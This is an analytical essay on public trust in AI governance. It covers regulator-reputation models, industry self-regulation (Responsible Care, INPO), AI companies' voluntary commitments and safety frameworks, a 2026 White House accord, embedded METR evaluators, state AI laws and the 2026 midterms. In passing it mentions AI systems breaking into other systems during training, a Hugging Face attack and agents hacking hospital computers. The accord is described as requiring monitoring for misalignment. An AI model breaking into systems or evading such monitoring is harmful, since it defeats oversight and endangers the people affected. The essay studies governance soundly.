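The outcome improves when users can see each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if the regulator is good. A regulator that enforces the rules then earns b − c, which is 3.5 with the values Alalawi and colleagues use (b = 4 and c = 0.5), while one that does not enforce them earns nothing. A developer then complies as well, because safety lowers its payoff by 0.5 and the penalty for skimping is 1.5.

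Blanket distrust works no better than blind trust in this model. If users reject AI no matter what the regulator does, a good regulator loses c and gains nothing, so it has no reason to enforce the rules. Public distrust helps only when people relax it for regulators who have earned their confidence.

Most people cannot inspect a regulator themselves. Alalawi and colleagues recommend registering models, so that users know which evaluation applies to which system, and having evaluators publish their planned tests. A follow-up study, *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), adds commentators who inform users about developers and regulators. This is realistic, but people then have to decide which commentators to trust.

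The model also measures trust by adoption, although many people use AI without trusting it. *Trust or Check?* (2026) instead defines trust as checking up on someone less often.

A more serious problem is that people who refuse to use AI are completely safe in Alalawi and colleagues' model. In reality, a person who never uses ChatGPT could still die in a catastrophe that OpenAI caused. People who object to that risk have to act as voters, and a voter's decision affects any particular regulator much less than a customer's decision does in the model.

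### Whether distrust leads to too many rules

Some people fear that a distrustful public will demand rules that do more harm than good, citing nuclear power as an example. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, releasing little radiation. American regulators then added safety requirements, and plants already under construction took longer and cost more to finish. Utilities continued to burn coal, and its air pollution has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have. If strict rules kept coal plants open, they may have caused more deaths than they prevented.

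How much regulation contributed to the nuclear industry's decline is disputed. Orders for new American reactors had already slumped by the mid-1970s, when electricity demand began to grow more slowly than utilities had expected. Stricter rules made an existing problem worse, but distrust alone did not stop reactor construction.

Weak rules can also ruin an industry's reputation. After a tsunami led to meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, an investigation commissioned by parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the operator, the regulators and the government. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012, and none of its reactors produced electricity between September 2013 and August 2015. Stricter supervision before the accident would have cost the industry much less.

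In Aghion and colleagues' model, when the possible damage is very large, regulating needlessly does less harm than failing to regulate. Regulating a society where everyone is civic causes a loss of 0.5 per person, whatever the value of e, the damage an uncivic business could do. Leaving a wholly uncivic society unregulated causes a loss of 0.88 if e is 2, and about 4.9 if e is 10.

That conclusion assumes that the gains are limited, because the model caps each business's output at 1. Bostrom expects superintelligence to prevent most daily deaths, and anyone who agrees with him should count delay as a grave harm as well. To judge whether AI rules are excessive, people therefore have to estimate both the danger and the benefit, and they can't infer either from nuclear power.

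The cost of checking developers also affects whether users trust AI. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, raising the cost of enforcement from 0.5 to 5 puts it above the regulator's funding of 4, so even a regulator with a good reputation loses by doing its job. Discerning users then refuse to adopt AI, including systems that would have benefited them. Critics of nuclear regulation describe a similar outcome, but here the cause is that good regulation costs too much to carry out. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that governments build up their own capacity to test large models and subsidise promising evaluators. *Trust or Check?* likewise concludes that cheaper monitoring would encourage developers to be trustworthy and help users decide how far to trust them.

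## Whether self-regulation can earn trust

Many Americans would rather have independent experts check AI than have companies or officials do it. In Anthropic's survey, 43 per cent trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, far more than trusted the federal government (20 per cent) or AI companies. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It* cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 72 per cent said independent experts should test AI products for safety. Yet frontier developers still write most of the safety rules they follow and usually judge their own compliance.

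Outsiders have good reason to believe a company's promise when breaking it would cost the company more than keeping it. Suppose a promised precaution costs $50 million and outsiders have a 10 per cent chance of discovering that the company skipped it. A company that cares only about money will keep its promise only if discovery would cost it more than $500 million in fines, lawsuits or lost customers. If inspectors raise the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, the loss need only exceed $100 million. When the promise is vague, no penalty will deter the company, because nobody can prove that it broke the promise.

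### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Americans already disliked chemical companies, and between 1980 and 1990 the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, found that associations police their members only in industries that people consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

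The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched its code, Responsible Care, in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel members that persistently ignored the code but had never done so.

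In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the business-school researchers King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked. They used the reports of toxic emissions that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

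Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, the difference could have been due to chance, but that comparison relies on only the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed it down. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

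King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. A heavy polluter can join to hide among cleaner companies, which economists call adverse selection. Once it has joined, it faces less outside pressure and can neglect the costly parts of the code, which they call moral hazard. Meanwhile, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Non-members cut theirs faster after 1990, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention to them.

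By 2002 the industry had responded to criticism by replacing the old codes and adding a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. INPO sends teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, to inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives hear the criticism in person. At a yearly conference, they also see a private ranking of all the operators from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*.

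Bad grades affect what a plant pays for insurance, and in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed a problem (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). If a plant's performance stays poor, INPO takes the matter to the company's board. INPO did not have this authority from the start. According to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, some members challenged the institute in its first five years, and the industry responded by making it stronger.

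INPO also had help that a voluntary body cannot create for itself. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant that ignored INPO, and INPO twice passed its findings to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Operators also had a financial stake in one another's safety, because the Price-Anderson Act requires all of them to contribute to compensation after a major accident at any plant. The commentator Jack Devanney writes that this made them "the effective insurers of each other". *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's book and the main study of INPO, takes its title from this dependence.

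Camacho, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO was founded. It is hard to tell how much of that record is due to INPO, because there are no non-members to compare, as King and Lenox's test requires, and the NRC tightened its own requirements over the same period. Several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join, so membership may not stay universal.

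INPO's success also hasn't persuaded people that an industry can do without a regulator. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission considered proposing a similar body for oil companies. Its co-chairman said the body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations may have made operators more trustworthy, but it keeps its reports confidential, so people outside the industry cannot use its grades to decide which operators to trust. They have to rely on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has access to plants and can act on what it finds.

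The two programmes suggest that effective self-regulation needs four things: clear duties, outside checks, penalties, and a reason for each company to care about the others' failures. Responsible Care had only the last, because its members shared a reputation, and this was not enough to make the programme effective.

### The promises of 2023

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft, but nobody set up a system to check whether the companies kept them.

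In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its model to find flaws. A company earned a point on a question if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every question. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

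The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. Companies did best on promises that required little sacrifice. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9 per cent, but that does not match the company scores they report.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

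The researchers counted only what companies disclosed about themselves, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret, so a score of zero doesn't prove that it broke its promise. A company that earned a point might have done the same thing without the promise. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically.

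Vague wording made scoring harder. The companies had promised to protect children, for instance, and Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what companies must do, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public verify the results.

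### Safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are more specific because each developer writes one for its own models. For each dangerous ability, the developer decides in advance what evidence would show that a model has it. If that evidence appears, the framework requires stronger safeguards, for example against theft or misuse, before the company goes further.

A company that writes its own safety framework also interprets it. One threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, recounts that after METR reported on Anthropic in November 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have crossed that threshold already. Cotra can argue this publicly, but Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

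A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped that promise in a new version of its framework that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It would instead publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

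Critics saw the change as the end of voluntary pauses, and it fits the Safety Index graders' complaint about "moving the goalposts". Anthropic reasonably argues that one company's pause might achieve little, and it announced the change openly. But the promise to pause was valuable only if Anthropic would keep it under competitive pressure. Outsiders now have less reason to rely on its other promises when keeping them would mean falling behind competitors.

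OpenAI paused later that year without a law requiring it, but only after failures. Anthropic's old promise, by contrast, was meant to stop work before anything went wrong.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title refers to AI in general, because Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026)). The accord is one page long and asks each company for four layers of oversight:

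1. Controls that monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports from both.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the aim of the "super intelligence" accord was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend" (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. The heads of Microsoft and other technology companies attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only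 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by giving an outside auditor a formal role and making specific directors responsible. It is less precise about what the auditor should do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no auditor and prescribes no testing method. None of the accord's four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

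When officials met the signatories on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, but it is much harder to check whether the auditor is any good.

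| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear duties | Many practices, no required results | Detailed performance objectives | Four layers of oversight, with minimum standards left to the companies |
| Outside checks | None; companies assessed themselves | Inspections by INPO and staff from other plants | An auditor that each company hires |
| Penalties | Expulsion, which the association never used | Insurance costs, pressure on the board, and a regulator that can close a plant | None |
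| Exposure to others' failures | Shared reputation | Shared reputation and shared liability | Shared reputation |

Lawsuits could indirectly attach a penalty to the accord. The law firm Arnold & Porter observes that voluntary commitments can come to define what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If an AI system later caused harm, a court might ask why its developer had no outside auditor when its competitors did. This would take years and depend on someone being able to sue.

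In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), another law firm, Crowell & Moring, sees the accord as a retreat. In June Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, but in September he praised companies for "self-policing". The accord does leave open the possibility that its measures will become law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

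Anthropic went beyond the accord in October, when it gave six METR researchers roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk-assessment staff. The researchers received company laptops and office space, and Anthropic encouraged employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's assessments. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement.

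The value of such access to the public depends on what evaluators may publish, and the terms of three reviews in 2026 differed considerably:

| Review | Evaluators | What the company could remove | Whether evaluators could disclose removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot at OpenAI, 21 July–11 August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research | Sensitive information, from what was already only a broad summary | No |
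| METR's study of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic, 12 August–29 October | METR | Any non-public information | Yes |
| Embedded evaluation at Anthropic, announced in October | Six METR researchers | Narrow categories, including customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture | Yes, and they may say whether they think a removal was justified |

OpenAI received a 61-page report from the pilot, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Readers of the public summary could not tell how much important information it left out.

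METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

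METR says in its statement on the redactions, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that it could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the published version, on the grounds that it might help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than it would like.

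According to thezvi, the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outside experts cannot check the finding that there were none, which is among the most alarming in the study. Still, METR was free to say what was missing, which makes the study more credible than a report with undisclosed cuts. Readers who accept its conclusions are trusting METR, which has no models to sell, instead of Anthropic. It is unclear how much of the same evidence Anthropic could withhold under the October terms, since "model architecture" could be read narrowly or broadly.

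Anthropic also chose its evaluator. METR is so far the only organisation in the highest of the company's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval, while those in the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. The accord also lets each company hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Refusing payment, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, solves only part of the problem, because an unpaid evaluator still needs the company's permission to come back. INPO reduces this dependence because the whole industry funds it, so a plant that dislikes its inspectors cannot hire others. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the evaluators.

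Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Those inspectors far outnumber METR's team and work for a government that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, though he called the access a real step and other security specialists were more enthusiastic (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Even a much larger team could not read everything, so it could still miss a danger.

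AI companies have also tried checking one another, somewhat as nuclear operators do. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. But they did not inspect each other's laboratories, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during internal training and testing, often with unreleased models.

### Penalties and competition

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in some ways that favour self-regulation. A handful of companies develop most of it, so each can watch the others, and a disaster at one would probably bring public anger and new rules for all. Each might therefore benefit from an inspectorate that kept the others careful.

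Competition makes such an inspectorate harder to run. King and Lenox note that government regulation reduced economic competition between nuclear operators, who could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI developers guard their methods closely. Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that they fear embedded evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Antitrust law can also prevent an industry from punishing its own members, because companies could use such powers to drive out a competitor.

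AI developers have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act either. If one company's AI agents hack into a hospital's computers, its competitors do not help pay for the damage. A shared compensation fund, with higher contributions from developers that failed inspections, would give each company a financial reason to press the others to be careful. Like ordinary liability, though, it would give them too little reason to prevent a catastrophe that killed everyone, and the prospect of dying themselves does not deter developers who underestimate the danger.

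An effective inspectorate therefore probably needs the backing of a regulator. Andrew King reached a similar conclusion about self-regulation in general in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, writing that successful programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

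### Why companies ask for binding rules

The chemical manufacturers' association was formed to protect its members from harmful regulation. Some AI developers now ask to be regulated. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned. Anthropic had already proposed requiring independent testing of frontier models and giving the government power to block or recall dangerous ones.

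A developer that sincerely wants to be careful has good reason to prefer a law to its own policy. A law is more credible than a promise because it can carry a penalty and the company cannot rewrite it when circumstances change. A law also binds competitors. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because others might carry on, and that reason would largely disappear if every American developer faced the same requirement, though foreign developers might still continue.

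The same law could bring established developers commercial advantages. If testing cost $20 million a year, for instance, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earned $20 billion and 20 per cent at one that earned $100 million. Anthropic's proposal, however, covers only frontier models, which would spare most small companies. Established developers might also welcome a federal law because it could replace differing state laws.

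Both motives can be present at once, but some provisions help distinguish them. A power to block releases could cost Anthropic a lot of money because it would apply to the company's most valuable products, so proposing it is some evidence of sincerity. A general call for national rules costs a company nothing until legislators write them. Verasight's survey showed that the public gives companies little credit for either kind of proposal. The companies' lobbying on specific bills, especially bills that would restrict their own models, is better evidence of what they want.

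## How distrust has affected elections and laws

Large majorities of Americans want AI regulated, but by the midterm elections of November 2026 Congress had passed no safety law for frontier developers. California and New York had passed such laws, both weaker than their sponsors first proposed. The public favoured regulation throughout, so public opinion alone cannot explain which bills passed.

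### Quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Company managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed, and Culpepper argues that this was because hardly any voters were paying attention. Politicians win few votes by mastering a subject the public ignores, so they rely on the companies' expertise, and so do most journalists. When the public pays more attention, a politician who sides with the industry risks losing votes, and lobbyists' access and expertise count for less. Managers had much more trouble getting the rules they wanted on executive pay, which angers people, than on takeovers.

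Business has this advantage partly because each company has more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $200 million a year each and be worth $10 a year to each of 260 million adults. The public would gain $2.6 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion. Each company could still justify spending millions on lobbyists, but hardly anyone would call a senator over $10.

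Elections reflect public views on AI only roughly, because a voter chooses between two candidates who differ on dozens of issues. Someone who wants AI regulated but cares more about prices will vote on prices. For AI to affect their choice, voters also need to believe one party would handle it better. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, 60 per cent of respondents wanted more regulation, but only 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 25 per cent the Republicans. Most trusted neither or didn't know.

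### The state laws

California's SB 1047, sponsored by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut the models down. The state could have sued over severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously supported it after winning amendments. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

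Opinion polls gave Newsom little guidance. Polls commissioned by the bill's supporters found large majorities in favour, but one by California's Chamber of Commerce found more opposition than support. When few people have heard of a bill, their answers depend heavily on how the pollster describes it. The veto fits Culpepper's theory, since the companies cared a great deal about the bill and most voters were not paying attention. But lobbying may not have decided the matter, because some independent AI researchers also opposed the bill.

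Wiener later introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, but it does not require outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. Most leading developers already published frameworks, so the publication rule required little change from them, but they are now legally required to follow what they publish.

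SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. That would hardly deter a company that could save $50 million by skipping a promised precaution, even if it were certain to be caught. The law therefore relies mostly on publicity, which deters companies only if the public reacts.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The act takes effect in January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter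 deadline than California's.

| Bill | Result | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed, September 2024 | Testing, ability to shut models down, outside audits | Tied to the cost of training the model |
| SB 53, California | Signed, September 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed, December 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

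Both governors ended up signing laws that require disclosure, which companies dislike much less than limits on what they may release. Lobbying probably affected the content of these laws more than whether the states passed any.

Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, concern who should check the developers. As first drafted, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. This protection would encourage companies to seek certification but weaken the threat of liability, which matters most if a certifier is lenient. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to register with the state and allowing people to report auditors' misconduct. It addresses the problem of auditors who depend on the companies they inspect, but few voters are likely to have a view on registering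 auditors.

### Preemption

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill passed by a single vote, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later admitted that she had voted for it without knowing about the ban, which makes the episode a good example of quiet politics.

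Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the ban, as did campaigners for children's safety. Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a shorter ban with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn, but she withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Many objections concerned children and states' rights, so the vote is weak evidence of distrust of frontier developers in particular.

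Supporters of preemption then failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatening to withhold broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered onerous. An executive order alone cannot override state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass a national framework that would override state AI laws. The industry's largest political network was still campaigning for a national framework in November.

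The midterms gave Democrats control of the new Congress, but Trump can veto whatever it passes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the 100-member Senate to overcome a filibuster. This makes it much easier to block or dilute a law than to pass one (NDTV Profit, 2026). Deadlock normally favours companies that want to avoid regulation, but deadlock on preemption leaves the state laws in force unless a court strikes them down. Companies may therefore have to accept some federal safety duties in return for a single set of rules.

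Investigations need far fewer votes than legislation. In September 2026 the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, that investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. After the midterms, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, promised so many subpoenas that technology executives would "need to plant new forests". Subpoenas can expose what a company knew, but they do not impose safety duties on it.

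### Money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) fought over AI policy in 2026. One, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. The other, Public First, wants stricter safeguards. Leading the Future's main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

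Public First also has money from the industry. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a linked non-profit on condition that the non-profit spend none of it on elections. A large donation for a non-profit's other work can still let it spend more of its remaining funds on politics. The contest was therefore partly between people at two rival developers, so Public First's victories were not simply victories of the public over the industry.

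| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Share elected | 85% | 59% |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |

These figures come mostly from NDTV Profit. A tracker run by the writer Molly White gives a lower total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Both totals are much smaller than the more than $445 million Elon Musk spent on the election, apparently mostly for reasons other than AI policy.

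Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence that its money changed votes, because it backed many candidates who were going to win anyway. If, for example, 42 of its 48 candidates each had a 97 per cent chance of winning and the other six each had a 20 per cent chance, it could expect about 42 winners without influencing any voters. Sledge analysed federal spending records up to late October and found that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Several of Leading the Future's riskier choices lost. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* lists the Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, who each had more than $500,000 of support.

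Spending on safe seats can still help a group that mainly wants to prevent legislation, since candidates who are certain to win will vote on every AI bill. But the candidates it supports may not agree with it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, and he then publicly supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

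### Alex Bores and Darline Graham

Alex Bores, a New York legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June 2026. Leading the Future spent money to defeat him, following a strategy the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. In that election, a super PAC called Fairshake spent heavily to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward those who might be friendly to the industry. Such spending is partly meant to frighten other legislators, and a candidate's defeat can do that even if voters had other reasons for it.

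Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the primary did not measure voters' support for regulation. It also did not show that higher spending wins elections, since the groups supporting Bores spent almost twice as much as those opposing him.

Leading the Future works best when few voters are watching, but it had drawn attention to itself in the country's largest media market, and it lost support from donors as a result. After OpenAI employees protested, Brockman abandoned a plan to give it another $25 million. In October its only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, said through a spokesman that he would not give again. Stan reports that Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

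In the autumn, two super PACs linked to the network spent about $4.8 million in South Carolina to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and won in a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Public First's leader, Brad Carson, concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you".

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The money arrived in the last weeks because the seat already looked vulnerable, so it probably did not cause Graham's difficulties. Andrews also campaigned on children's safety online and phone-free schools, and Democrats won statewide in Texas the same night. Graham's defeat does show that several million dollars from the industry was not enough to win a normally safe state.

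### What the exit polls measured

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. In an NBC News exit poll quoted by Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. 76 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

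CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. CBS and NBC used the same survey, the Voter Poll, so CBS's result does not independently confirm NBC's. According to SSRS (2026), the research company that ran the survey, ABC, CNN, Fox News, MS Now and the Associated Press also used it. The survey combined interviews at polling stations with post, telephone, text messages and online panels.

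Just before the election, only 3 per cent of voters in an ordinary NBC poll named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. Reason's *It Was a Data Center Election After All* (2026) argues that even 3 per cent is a lot for an issue that nobody would have named in 2024. The two results are compatible because one question made people choose a single issue and the other let them call any number of issues important. Nazzaro and Frazin list the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy as voters' top concerns, and describe data centres as one of several factors in the Democrats' victory.

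People are also poor judges of why they voted as they did. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centres may sincerely call them a major factor in her vote, even though she would have voted Democratic anyway. An issue can decide an election only if it changes people's choices or brings out voters who would otherwise have stayed at home.

### Whether distrust caused the results

In the Politico report *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) call the Democratic victories a repudiation of Silicon Valley's biggest donors. They describe winning candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who used voters' unease about data centres. They also quote the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes, who said her party's message about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it was needed most. But they acknowledge that Republicans also faced "strong national headwinds".

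*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Huddleston and Gardner, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, distinguishes between AI's role in the campaign, its role in voters' decisions and on the ballot, and the effect of the results on policy. The distinction is useful because AI can be prominent in a campaign without deciding the outcome, and a result can frighten legislators even if they misunderstand its cause.

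A national swing against Trump explains much of the result without AI as a factor. The president's party nearly always loses seats in a midterm election. In the Associated Press's version of the Voter Poll, about 4 in 10 voters said they wanted to express opposition to Trump, while fewer than 2 in 10 wanted to support him (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the Republican losses to the economic issues that had helped Trump win in 2024.

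Few voters changed parties. The National Memo's *Poll* (2026) reports that about 6 per cent of Republican voters chose a Democrat, compared with 5 per cent in 2024, and that more people who voted Republican in 2024 stayed at home than people who voted Democratic. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted Republican. If the issue helped Democrats, it probably did so mainly by winning over independents or discouraging Republicans from voting.

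The best evidence for an effect is an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Among people who opposed data centres, 48 per cent intended to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with intending to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But people often adopt the opinions of candidates they already like, and many Democratic candidates were campaigning against data centres. Voting intentions could therefore have influenced opinions about data centres as well as the reverse.

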